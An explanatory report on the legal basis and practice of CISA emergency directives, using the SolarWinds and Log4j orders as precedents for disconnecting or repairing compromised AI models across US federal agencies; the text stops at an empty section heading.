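# CISA emergency directives as a template for rapid response to AI incidents in federal systems

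## How emergency directives to federal agencies work

An emergency directive is an order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to the heads of other federal agencies. It tells them to act quickly on their own computer systems, for example by disconnecting a device, installing a patch, searching for an intruder or reporting what they have found. Congress created CISA in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its emergency directives bind the civilian agencies of the executive branch, from the Treasury to small commissions, and the deadlines can be very short. *ED 25-03*, issued on September 25, 2025, gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. the next day to test their public-facing Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in, and required them to disconnect any that failed.

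Civilian agencies now also use AI models. Many are hosted, meaning they run on a vendor's or cloud provider's computers and staff access them over a network. An attacker could tamper with such a model, or it could malfunction without an attack. In either case, someone might have to disconnect or repair it across dozens of agencies at once. CISA's directives are the obvious tool, since they already do this for firewalls and network software. Whether CISA could use them for AI systems, and how quickly, depends first on the statute that authorizes them.

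### Two kinds of order

The power to issue emergency directives comes from section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted on December 18, 2014, as part of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. The section divides responsibility for protecting agencies' systems between two officials. The director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets information security policy. The Secretary of Homeland Security sees that agencies carry it out, and can issue binding operational directives for that purpose. Section 3552 defines these directives as compulsory directions to an agency for safeguarding federal information and systems.

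Binding operational directives are standing orders. The best known, Directive 22-01, set deadlines for agencies to fix every flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers already use. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) announced Directive 26-04, which reworks that order and an older one so that agencies patch high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest.

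Congress created emergency directives on December 18, 2015, exactly a year after the first statute, by adding subsection (h) to section 3553 through the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. They differ from the older binding operational directives in their trigger and in the conditions Congress attached. Urgency alone does not distinguish the two, because a binding operational directive can also address "exigent risks".

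| | Binding operational directive | Emergency directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | 44 U.S.C. 3553(b)(2) | 44 U.S.C. 3553(h) |
| Trigger | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that is a substantial threat to an agency's information security |
| OMB's part | Can revise or repeal an order that departs from its policies | Helps write the procedures; must hear of each order immediately |
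| Means and duration | No special rule | Least intrusive means; shortest practicable period |
| Notice to companies | CISA owes none before issuing the order | The procedures must provide for notice to third parties whom the order may affect |

OMB has more control over standing orders than over emergency directives, because standing orders exist to carry out OMB policies, while an emergency directive does not need to be based on one. The White House can still stop either kind, because under subsection (g) the Secretary uses every power in the section subject to the president's direction and in coordination with OMB.

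### The emergency power, clause by clause

CISA may act on a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident. It does not need proof, and an unpatched flaw can be enough even without a break-in. The danger must be a substantial threat to the information security of "an agency", so a problem at one department can justify an order. Congress set no figure for "substantial" and left the thresholds to the procedures. It defined "information security" as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. That definition fits an AI model controlled by an intruder better than one that misbehaves on its own.

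An emergency directive can require "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system", with no list of permitted measures. *ED 21-01*, CISA's December 2020 directive on SolarWinds Orion network software, required agencies to copy machines' memory for analysis, shut the product off, rebuild servers and reset passwords. The action must be "lawful", so a directive does not permit an agency to do what another statute forbids. It must also concern the system's "operation", which most naturally covers running, isolating and repairing the system, and less easily covers cancelling the contract that paid for it.

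Congress extended the power to systems that another entity, such as a contractor or cloud provider, uses or operates on an agency's behalf. But the order goes to the agency head, and the agency has to pass it on. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that Directive 26-04, the standing order of June 2026, does not apply to contractors, so CISA told agencies to review their contracts with them.

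FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes commercial cloud services for agency use, can contact cloud providers about a directive so that each agency doesn't have to question each provider separately. On the evening of February 25, 2026, it emailed every provider in its marketplace about a new directive on Cisco networking equipment. The message, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), told providers to finish the required actions and report back within two days, and noted that CISA had set the deadline. If a provider has no FedRAMP authorization, agencies have to question it themselves.

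Subsection (h)(4) limits the emergency power to two purposes. CISA may use it to protect agency information from the harms in the definition of information security, or to make agencies fix or guard against security risks that CISA has identified. For the second purpose, the power covers an agency's information wherever someone holds it on the agency's behalf, but it covers only "that portion" of a system that the agency, its contractor or another organization acting for it uses or operates. If a vendor served one AI model to agencies and the public from the same computers, CISA could tell agencies to disconnect from it or to have the vendor repair the part that serves them, but the order could not cover the public service.

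Subsection (h)(2) attaches duties to this power. The Secretary must work with OMB to write procedures that set thresholds for issuing directives, protect privacy and civil liberties, and provide for notice to third parties. Each directive must state its reasons and duration. The Secretary must use "the least intrusive means possible under the circumstances" and keep the directive in force for the shortest period practicable. No directive may conflict with the government-wide security standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and issued by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also report to Congress by February 1 each year on the actions taken.

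These limits are looser than they sound. The "least intrusive" requirement did not prevent CISA from ordering agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, because CISA knew of no other measure that worked at the time. The limit on duration has been even looser. In January 2026, CISA closed ten emergency directives at once, citing its duty to keep directives as short as possible in a statement carried by HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives* reports that the ten included the SolarWinds order, which was by then five years old. CISA said it closed the directives because agencies had done the work or Directive 22-01 now covered it.

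The statute gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and section 2205(3) of the Homeland Security Act delegates it to CISA's director. Section 3554 of title 44 requires agencies to comply. CISA cites both sections at the top of its directives.

An early draft of subsection (h), proposed by US Senators Ayotte, McCaskill and Johnson, would have gone further by letting the Secretary issue directives "notwithstanding section 3554", the section that makes each agency head responsible for the security of that agency's systems. Congress left those words out of the clause on directives. CISA can therefore order work on a system, but the agency head does that work and stays in charge of the system.

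### Systems outside CISA's reach

The largest exclusion covers national security systems. Under Congress's definition, a system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon; if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission; or if it holds classified information. Routine business software such as payroll does not count as critical to a mission. The definition applies regardless of which agency owns the system, so CISA's directives do not cover a civilian agency's classified network.

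Congress also excluded some other systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but only those handling information whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's or the agency's mission. CISA described a broader exclusion in *ED 25-03*, writing that its directives do not apply to systems operated by the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, or by the intelligence community. Its general page, *Cybersecurity Directives*, is closer to the statute and excludes only "certain" systems operated by them. The wording of the statute appears to give the Secretary power over a Pentagon office tool whose compromise would not have a debilitating impact, but CISA's orders do not cover it.

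Emergency directives also don't bind private companies or state governments, though CISA usually encourages them to comply voluntarily. When CISA (2025) announced the Cisco directive, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, urged all organizations with the same devices to take the same steps.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has held a parallel power over systems that CISA cannot reach since January 2022, when President Joe Biden created it in the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022). The memorandum allowed the NSA's director, acting as "National Manager" for national security systems, to issue both emergency directives and binding operational directives. Its wording closely follows the statute on CISA's directives. It also required the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security to set up procedures for sharing their directives with each other immediately. Each then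 had to consider whether to adopt the other's requirements, and had seven days to inform the president's national security adviser of its decision.

President Donald Trump replaced that memorandum on June 12, 2026, as HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reported. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the NSA's director keeps the power to issue emergency directives on almost the same terms. Responsibility for standing directives passes to the Committee on National Security Systems, whose four members come from the Pentagon, the intelligence community, OMB and the NSA. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the NSA's existing standing directives to keep under its own name. OMB, with the NSA's support, oversees how civilian agencies outside the intelligence community comply on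 the national security systems they own.

The 2026 memorandum does not include the seven-day exchange with Homeland Security. Under it, the NSA "may partner and collaborate" with CISA, and CISA's director may recommend an adviser to the committee. If the same AI model ran on ordinary and classified networks, removing it everywhere would take one order from CISA and another from the NSA, and the memorandum sets no deadline for making the two orders consistent.

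### What a directive contains

*ED 25-03*, the order on Cisco devices, is a typical example. It opens with a paragraph of law that quotes subsection (h) and sets out the delegation to CISA's director, the duty to comply and the exclusions. A background section then gives the finding on which the order depends. CISA describes a widespread campaign in which an advanced attacker took over Cisco devices and altered their permanent memory to keep access through restarts and upgrades. It names two flaws and declares that they pose "an unacceptable risk to federal information systems".

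The required actions make up most of the document, and CISA wrote them as a decision tree. Agencies first had to identify every device of the affected types. For each public-facing hardware model, they had to copy the contents of its memory and send them to CISA by the end of September 26. If the result was "Compromise Detected", they had to disconnect the device immediately, leave it powered on to preserve evidence, and report the incident. If the device was clean, they had to retire it by September 30 if its manufacturer's support ended that month. They had to update newer models by September 26 and install each later update within 48 hours of its release. An agency that could not retire an old device on time could instead install the latest update, explain to CISA which critical mission prevented its retirement, and submit a plan for retiring it later.

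Every agency then had to send CISA a complete inventory of the affected products by October 2, with the actions taken and their results. The order also covered systems hosted by third parties, and each agency was responsible for keeping an inventory of those systems and getting status updates from the hosts. CISA's own tasks included providing a reporting template, helping agencies that lacked the technical skills, and reporting on compliance across government by February 1, 2026.

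A directive should also have an end date, or at least an end condition. Congress told the Secretary to specify the duration of every directive. *ED 21-01* had a "Duration" section, under which the order would last until all agencies had applied a forthcoming patch or CISA ended it by other means, but *ED 25-03* has no such section. CISA can also add to an order after issuing it. On March 11, 2026, two weeks after issuing its directive on Cisco networking equipment, CISA added new actions and a further reporting requirement (CISA, 2026).

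### If an agency does not comply

Section 3553 sets no penalty for an agency that ignores a directive, and CISA cannot dismiss or discipline another agency's officials. It can instead monitor what agencies do, call their senior officials to meetings and offer technical assistance. For the 2025 Cisco order, CISA promised to "assess and support agency adherence". In February 2026, it committed to monitoring progress and giving technical help, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026).

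Some of these means still put pressure on agencies. In the SolarWinds order, CISA required each department's chief information officer to attest that the affected devices were off the network or powered down, so a named official vouched for the answer. In January 2021, Congress allowed CISA to hunt for threats and vulnerabilities inside federal systems without first notifying an agency or getting its permission, so CISA no longer has to rely on such answers alone. CISA can also report what it learns to senior officials. Its February 2026 report on the Cisco order was to go to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, OMB and the government's chief information security officer, with a list of outstanding issues.

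This work requires staff. In October 2026, CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. It still had only an acting chief in November, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*.

The real power to enforce directives belongs to OMB. Congress charged its director with overseeing agencies' compliance and enforcing it through section 11303 of title 40. That section, from a 1996 law on government technology, lets OMB recommend less money for an agency's information technology or restrict money that Congress has already appropriated. OMB's oversight extends even to national security systems. Every February 1, OMB and the Secretary must tell Congress which enforcement actions they have taken. A threat to next year's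 budget may well persuade a reluctant department to comply over some months, but it is a poor tool for the first 48 hours of an emergency, when the more likely obstacle is that an agency does not know where the affected software is.

### When a directive would be too slow

Subsection (h)(3) covers cases where an order might not work in time. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security bypass the agency and authorize the use of the government's own intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect agency systems. The enacted text of this subsection keeps the words "notwithstanding section 3554," so the Secretary can act despite the agency head's responsibility for the system.

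The Secretary may use the tools only after finding that a threat is imminent, that neither kind of directive is reasonably likely to bring a timely response, and that the threat outweighs the harm the tools might do. The action must be otherwise lawful and follow procedures that the Secretary has already drawn up and submitted to Congress. The Secretary must notify OMB and the head and chief information officer of each agency concerned beforehand, and the congressional committees within seven days afterwards. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this power to anyone, including CISA's director.

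Under section 663 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Federal intrusion detection and prevention system*, the Secretary runs two tools that work on network traffic to and from agency systems. One detects cybersecurity risks, and the other blocks risky traffic or removes the risk from it. A companion provision requires civilian agencies to apply both tools to all information passing between their systems and the outside world. This could matter a good deal for a hosted AI model, because blocking traffic between an agency and the vendor would cut off the model without any action by the agency, but it would not stop a model running on the agency's own machines.

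There appears to be no public record of any Secretary using the power. The law requires notice to Congress but not publication, so a Secretary could have used it without the public knowing. It is safer to treat the power as untried.

Subsection (h)(3) also depends on a law that has repeatedly come close to expiring. In an older edition of the U.S. Code, the authority for the tools ends on March 14, 2025; in the April 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Termination*, it ends on September 30, 2026. That September, the House approved a stopgap funding bill that extends the authority to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), which covers a companion law with the same end date, reports that the stopgap was in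 force by early November. If Congress does not extend the authority past December 11, subsection (h)(3) will remain law, but there will be no legal authority for the tools it relies on. The power to issue emergency directives has no expiry date.

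## The 2020 order to disconnect SolarWinds software

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 on the evening of Sunday, December 13, 2020. It ordered every civilian agency using certain versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, to disconnect them from the network and confirm this by noon the next day. The order is a close precedent for shutting off an AI model because the danger came from a commercial product that agencies had bought and trusted.

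### A backdoor in a signed update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor many servers and network devices from one place. Administrators use it to see which machines are working, change network settings and manage patches. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* explains that Orion needs many highly privileged accounts to do this. An intruder who controls Orion can therefore use those accounts on any system that trusts them.

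At least 32 federal agencies had bought Orion since 2006, under 204 known contracts, according to a market research firm's analysis of procurement records cited in FedScoop's *SolarWinds' federal footprint is large, and compromise is a 'nightmare scenario'*. The firm considered these figures a minimum, partly because 48 resellers had won some of the contracts. The records did not show which agencies still used the software, so CISA had to ask them.

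The attackers had broken into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They inserted a malicious version of one Orion library file into the company's software production process. SolarWinds then signed the file with its genuine certificate, which computers check to confirm that software comes from its maker. The company sent out tampered updates between March and May 2020, according to findings by the security firm FireEye reported in SC Media's *After high profile hacks hit federal agencies, CISA demands drastic SolarWinds mitigation*. Customers who promptly installed these updates, which is normally the safe thing to do, also installed the backdoor.

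Once installed, the malicious code contacted an internet domain that the attackers controlled, using traffic that looked like Orion's own. For selected victims, the attackers replied with the address of a second server, which they used to control the victim's machine directly. Roughly 18,000 organizations downloaded the malicious update, but as of February 2021, only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies were known to have been compromised. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, gave these figures in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). In April 2021, the US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

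### The order of December 13

CISA issued the directive hours after Reuters reported that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. It was CISA's fifth emergency directive, according to CISA (2020). The attackers had been active since at least March, about nine months earlier.

The first step applied only to agencies with trained staff and the right tools ready. They had to copy the memory or the operating systems of the machines that ran Orion, look for newly created accounts, and search stored network traffic for unfamiliar outside domains. The copying came first because a machine's memory is erased when it loses power. CISA told all other agencies to go straight to the second step, so a lack of forensic skill did not delay the shutdown.

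In the second step, agencies had to immediately disconnect or power down Orion versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1 (HF means hotfix, a small urgent update). CISA later explained that if an agency could copy the evidence, or was looking for a contractor who could, it should take the machine off the network but leave it running. Otherwise, the agency should switch the machine off. Agencies also had to block internet traffic to and from any machine with any version of Orion installed, and remove every account the attackers controlled.

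The order was simple to write because disconnection was the only known option. With an AI model, CISA might have milder options, such as withdrawing the model's access to files and software tools, and would have to decide whether one of them was enough.

Under the third step, agencies had until noon on Monday, December 14, to report an incident if they found either of two named files. CISA identified the first, the tampered library, by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. An agency could search for that hash automatically across thousands of machines. However, a hash matches only one version of a file, and the tampered library existed in at least four, so an agency that found no match could still have the backdoor. CISA said it would send further indicators of compromise. The same technique would work for an AI model that an agency runs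 on its own machines, since the model is a set of files, but the agency would have no file to check if the model were hosted elsewhere.

The fourth step was the most demanding. After removing the attackers' accounts, agencies had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild it from trusted sources, and reset every password or other credential stored in Orion. Where Orion monitored a whole department, this could have meant rebuilding most of its network. CISA replaced this step with narrower requirements in January.

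In the fifth step, each department's chief information officer had to submit an attestation, also by noon on Monday. The Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act gives these officials authority over the information officers of their department's bureaus (Defense One, 2020). CISA could therefore collect one report per department instead of one from every bureau.

Until CISA gave further instructions, agencies could not reinstall Orion or reconnect the Windows machines that had run it to their main networks. They also could not use the patches SolarWinds was preparing. This reversed the usual advice to patch as fast as possible, but it made sense because the attackers had delivered the backdoor through an official update. Another update from SolarWinds could not be trusted until someone else had examined it.

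### How CISA revised the order

The first list of affected versions was too broad. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) records that on December 18, five days after the order, CISA divided the listed versions into those that contained the backdoor and those that did not. Five releases in the 2019.4 series had never contained it, so agencies had switched them off unnecessarily. Acting on the first night was probably still reasonable, because the backdoored versions would have stayed connected for those five days if CISA had waited for the exact list.

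Agencies could reconnect an Orion installation only if it had never run a backdoored version. They had to search their networks for every published sign of the attackers and find none. They also had to keep the machine off the internet, send its logs to the agency's security team, and formally accept the remaining risk. That risk was considerable because CISA had not yet lifted its ban on patches. For the next 12 days, agencies that reconnected Orion had to run old software with known flaws, and CISA warned that the attackers probably knew its code intimately.

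The December 18 guidance also required agencies to check with the outside providers that hosted their systems, as the Cisco order later did. In January, CISA specified that customer agencies had to report infected commercial providers, while federal agencies that provided services to other agencies had to report their own infections.

On December 30, CISA announced that the NSA had examined version 2020.2.1 HF2 and verified that it eliminated the malicious code. CISA had previously forbidden patches, but it now required agencies with clean copies still connected to install that version by the close of business on December 31. A repaired AI model would need a similar check by someone other than its vendor before agencies could safely reconnect it.

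On January 6, 2021, CISA sorted networks into three categories and gave each its own conditions for using Orion again.

| Category | What had happened on the network | Conditions for using Orion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It never ran a backdoored version | Upgrade to the version the NSA had checked, or a later one, and tighten its security settings |
| 2 | It ran a backdoored version, but forensic analysis showed at most the automatic first contact with the attackers' domain | Update CISA on the incident, rebuild Orion completely, reset all its accounts, and tighten its security settings |
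| 3 | It ran a backdoored version, and there was evidence that the attackers had gone further | Keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them |

CISA defined a network as all machines that trusted Orion or shared any account credentials with it, because an intruder could have moved between them. To place a network in Category 2, an agency had to show by forensic analysis that nothing worse had happened. If it could neither do the analysis nor search for traces of the attackers, it had to assume a breach and ask CISA for help finding a contractor. In its public alert, CISA also assigned a network to Category 3 if its contact with the attackers' domain had stopped suddenly before December 14 without action by its defenders, because the attackers might have ended that contact themselves after finding another way in.

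Agencies in every category that kept Orion also had to install later updates within 48 hours of release, keep its logs for at least 180 days in a separate central store, and block its traffic outside the part of the network used to manage devices. CISA said the NSA's check had limits, because the attackers had had long access to SolarWinds' build process for Orion and might know of other flaws that would remain after the backdoor was removed. CISA left each agency to weigh that risk against the value of monitoring its network.

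The last supplement, dated April 22, 2021, covered agencies where the attackers had gone beyond the first contact. CISA gave these agencies detailed, unpublished instructions directly, for before, during and after removing the intruders. Agencies had to finish by noon on July 16, 2021, seven months after the original order, or within 90 days of any later discovery of such activity. An agency that could not finish in time had to send CISA a plan with a completion date.

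### Removing the attackers

The order called for agencies to shut down Orion within hours, but removing the attackers took months because some of them no longer needed it. They had used their access to steal the certificates that some networks use to sign login tokens, which let users into email and other services. With these certificates, they could forge valid tokens and read email in the cloud. They also added their own credentials to existing Microsoft 365 applications.

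CISA also found intrusions that had started in other ways, such as through guessed passwords and poorly protected administrator accounts. Some victims did not use Orion, so an order about that product could not protect their networks. In January, CISA urged agencies to search for the attackers' other methods.

By December 15, private companies had redirected the attackers' domain to an address on a Microsoft blocklist. This stopped the backdoor from receiving new instructions through that domain at any organization, including the thousands outside CISA's authority. Like the shutdown, it did not help where the attackers had already moved to a different server.

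The order could limit further theft, but by then the attackers had already had about nine months to read and copy what they found. In the February 2021 briefing, Neuberger said that they had probably compromised any files or emails on the networks they had entered.

The cleanup took longer than officials had estimated. On March 12, 2021, a senior official said the government was in the third week of a four-week remediation. Each of the nine compromised agencies had to get an independent review of its work. Most had finished the review, and the rest would finish by the end of March, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). But CISA issued its new removal instructions in late April. In June, several agencies still had work to complete under the directive, according to passages from GAO's report in the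 House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). GAO warned in January 2022 that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to some networks.

Poor records were a major reason for the uncertainty. Six agencies told GAO that they could not generate and keep enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Some agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none. On the day of the order, even 180 days of logs went back only to mid-June 2020. SolarWinds had distributed the tampered updates before then, so the logs could not show how an intrusion in the spring had begun. CISA's 180-day rule for Orion's logs would not have covered the full nine months either. An investigation of a compromised AI model would face the same problem if agencies had not kept records of the model's inputs and actions,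 because a directive to preserve records cannot recover missing ones.

GAO also reported that agencies were often slow to share information with each other. Two of the agencies coordinating the response blamed restrictions on what they could share. GAO found that cooperation with private companies worked better and made the response more efficient. It did not list slow disconnection among its main lessons.

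Switching Orion off also deprived administrators of a tool for monitoring their networks just as they were searching them for intruders, and any agency that gave up Orion for good had to replace it. A retired senior official told FedScoop that the cleanup could take months and cost millions of dollars. There appears to be no public estimate of the harm caused by the loss of monitoring. GAO's main lessons do not mention interrupted services, which is weak evidence that agencies coped.

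Agencies could cope without Orion because it monitored the systems that did their work but did not do that work itself. Tax processing or benefit payments could continue while it was off, and administrators could use other tools or check machines by hand. If an agency had to disconnect an AI model that processed benefit claims, it would need staff or another system to take over the same day.

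## The 2021 order to find and patch Log4j

CISA's Emergency Directive 22-02, issued on December 17, 2021, told civilian agencies to find and fix Log4j, a small piece of free software inside thousands of other products. The SolarWinds order a year earlier had named one product that administrators had installed themselves, so agencies knew what to look for. But agencies had mostly never chosen Log4j and often did not know they had it. An AI model that other companies had built into their products would be similarly hard to find.

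### A flaw inside other products

Most programs keep a log of what happens while they run, such as logins and errors. Log4j is a library of ready-made code that developers build into their Java programs to write these logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and anyone can download it.

The flaw dates from July 2013, when Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a feature from an outside contributor. The feature let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a log entry, but Log4j did not properly check these requests. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces this history. President Biden had ordered the board created to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case.

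To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get a short line of text into a log, for example by typing it into a form on a website. Log4j treated the text as an instruction, contacted a server the attacker controlled, and ran the code it received. The attacker could then take over the machine without a password or any mistake by a user. NIST's analysts gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

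An attack could also pass through systems that did not use Log4j. A public website written in another language might accept the text without harm and send it to a Java system deeper in the agency's network, which would log it. An agency that checked only its internet-facing machines could therefore miss the vulnerable one.

No one, including Apache, had a list of the products that contained Log4j. By December 19, Google (2021) had counted more than 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. These were about 4% of the collection, and only a quarter of them had a fixed version. An earlier count of more than 35,000 had included packages that used only a related component, which turned out to be safe.

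Most of these packages used Log4j indirectly, through one or more other packages. In its earlier count, Google found the flaw more than one level down in over 80% of the packages, and five levels down in a majority. Repairs had to start at the deepest level and work upwards, with each developer waiting for the one below. Java developers also commonly specify an exact version of each package they rely on, so a fix often did not spread until someone changed the version number by hand.

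An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had privately reported the flaw to Apache on November 24. Another party made it public on December 9, a day before Apache released a corrected version. Five days after the public disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Some came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders had trouble telling them from attackers.

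### The order of December 17

CISA announced the directive in a bulletin sent at 10:52 a.m. on a Friday (CISA, 2021). *ED 22-02* (CISA, 2021) gave agencies until 5 p.m. on Thursday, December 23, to complete the search and deal with what they found.

Agencies first had to list every "solution stack" that accepted data from the internet, CISA's term for all the connected hardware and software needed to provide a service. The stack behind a website might include its databases, storage and login system as well as the web server. Because agencies had to examine whole stacks, the order covered Java systems that received text from a website written in another programming language.

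Second, agencies had to check all the software in those stacks against a public database that showed whether each product contained Log4j and whether the flaw affected it. CISA had launched the database on December 13 on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It drew on work by the Dutch government's cybersecurity center and an independent researcher, and many others then added products. Agencies had to request the addition of any product they used that was not listed, so each agency's search could save work for the others.

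For each affected product, agencies could install the vendor's update, apply one of CISA's temporary measures, or remove the product from the network. They had to update internet-facing devices immediately if an update was available. CISA later tightened these rules in its answers to agencies' questions. An agency had to install an update if there was one and otherwise remove the product, and it could use the temporary measures only if removal was impossible.

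CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02*, a companion document on these measures, describes what each could achieve.

| Temporary measure | CISA's assessment |
|---|---|
| Disable the software that uses Log4j | Effective, but may interrupt work and make other problems harder to see |
| Turn off the lookup feature | Effective, but may need a developer and affect how the product works |
| Disconnect the whole stack from the agency's network | Makes the risk of attack dramatically lower |
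| Move the stack to a separate part of the network | Offered as an option, without a stated drawback |
| Filter incoming web traffic | Important but incomplete, because attackers can get around the filter |
| Apply an unofficial patch | May limit the risk, but is not part of the official update |

CISA had no such set of options for SolarWinds Orion. For Log4j, it advised agencies to start with quick, simple measures to gain time for more complete ones. It still thought a limited interruption at a time the agency chose was usually better than one caused by an attacker.

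Patching would not remove an attacker who had already entered, so agencies also had to "assume compromise" of every stack that contained affected software, look for signs of an intruder and keep monitoring those stacks. One sign was a server that suddenly began to contact machines on the internet, because the attack made Log4j do this.

By 5 p.m. on December 28, agencies had to report each affected application to CISA, with its vendor, version and the action taken. They also had to confirm that CISA had a current list of their internet addresses. Like the SolarWinds order, this one covered systems hosted by outside providers. CISA was to report on progress across government to the Secretary of Homeland Security and OMB by February 15, 2022.

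Researchers found further flaws in Log4j while agencies were working to patch it. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates these flaws to December 14, 18 and 28, and each required a newer version. An agency that had installed the latest version on the day of the order was out of date a day later. On December 28, when the agencies' reports were due, CISA was recommending yet another version.

### Why the catalog was not enough

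CISA had already added Log4j to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on December 10. Directive 22-01, then five weeks old, gave agencies two weeks to fix a new entry, so the deadline was about December 24. The emergency directive moved that deadline up by only a day for most of the work, although it required agencies to patch internet-facing devices immediately.

CISA explained in its published answers why it issued the second order. The library had an update, but agencies usually could not install it themselves. They had to wait for each product's vendor to build it in, and many vendors had not yet done so. Agencies needed to know which systems to deal with first and what to do in the meantime. A catalog entry identifies a flaw and sets a deadline, while the emergency directive also specified how to search, where to start, which stopgaps were acceptable, and what to report.

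CISA justified the directive on five grounds: attackers were exploiting the flaws elsewhere, they were likely to continue, agencies used the software widely, the potential for a compromise was high, and a successful compromise could do serious damage. It did not claim that anyone had broken into an agency, and the statute allows a directive based on a vulnerability alone.

The order left some known gaps. It was compulsory only for software stacks that accepted data from the internet, though CISA strongly recommended the same steps everywhere. Agencies did not have to report version 1 of Log4j, which Apache had stopped supporting in 2015. CISA initially wrote that it would issue further instructions for other systems, but in the February 2022 edition of its answers it wrote only that it might do so.

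CISA later closed the emergency directive and transferred its requirements to Directive 22-01, a standing order. Agencies still had to fix Log4j in all affected software, including internal systems, wherever an update was available. This suited a flaw that would take years to eliminate, because the emergency could end while the work continued. But Log4j was then one of many flaws in the catalog, and agencies often fixed those late.

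Two audits give an idea of how many fixes were late. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated* (2023) examined the Internal Revenue Service. Between September and December 2022, the service had between 494 and 5,976 catalog vulnerabilities past their deadline and was not tracking another 14, MeriTalk reported. The Interior Department inspector general's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025) found 9,384 overdue catalog vulnerabilities at that department. The department's central technology office also had no inventory of systems reachable from the internet, which was the first thing the Log4j order had required almost four years earlier.

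Both counts show that some agencies could not reliably meet a standing deadline, even for flaws that attackers were known to be using. The counts cover the whole catalog, so they do not measure how much Log4j remained.

### What the search found and what it cost

Agencies moved quickly at first. An official told Federal News Network in December 2021 that CISA's calls about the order drew "thousands of staff" from across the civilian agencies. In January 2022, Eric Goldstein, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said agencies had fixed thousands of internet-connected assets and that CISA knew of no agency that attackers had compromised through Log4j. According to a clarification MeriTalk then obtained, all large agencies had sent in reports, but some had not finished, particularly where vendors had yet to release an update.

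The Department of Homeland Security invited outside security researchers to look for Log4j on its networks. They found 17 previously unidentified vulnerable assets, Goldstein told reporters in the January briefing covered by Federal News Network. That is a small number for a department of that size, but it suggests that an agency could carry out the ordered search in good faith and still miss some systems.

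Ordinary security scans could miss Log4j because they often look for installed programs, and Log4j could be a file packed inside another program. CISA told agencies to combine scans of networks and individual machines with manual searches and analysis of program code. In April 2022, CISA warned in an update to its *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance* that early searches might have covered only some of an organization's assets because so little information had been available. It also noted that organizations might know little about the software behind cloud services.

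One cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j, which is roughly 16 people working full time for a year. The board did not name the department or publish a total for the government, so the hours spent across all agencies cannot be calculated from this figure. The board found that the response delayed other important work, including fixes for other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

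The board gathered evidence from companies, federal agencies and foreign governments. The organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready, but few could respond as well or as quickly. Exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted, and when the board published its report in July 2022, it had not learned of any significant attacks through the flaw. It treated this finding with caution because many organizations did not collect or report such information. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

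### A breach after the deadline

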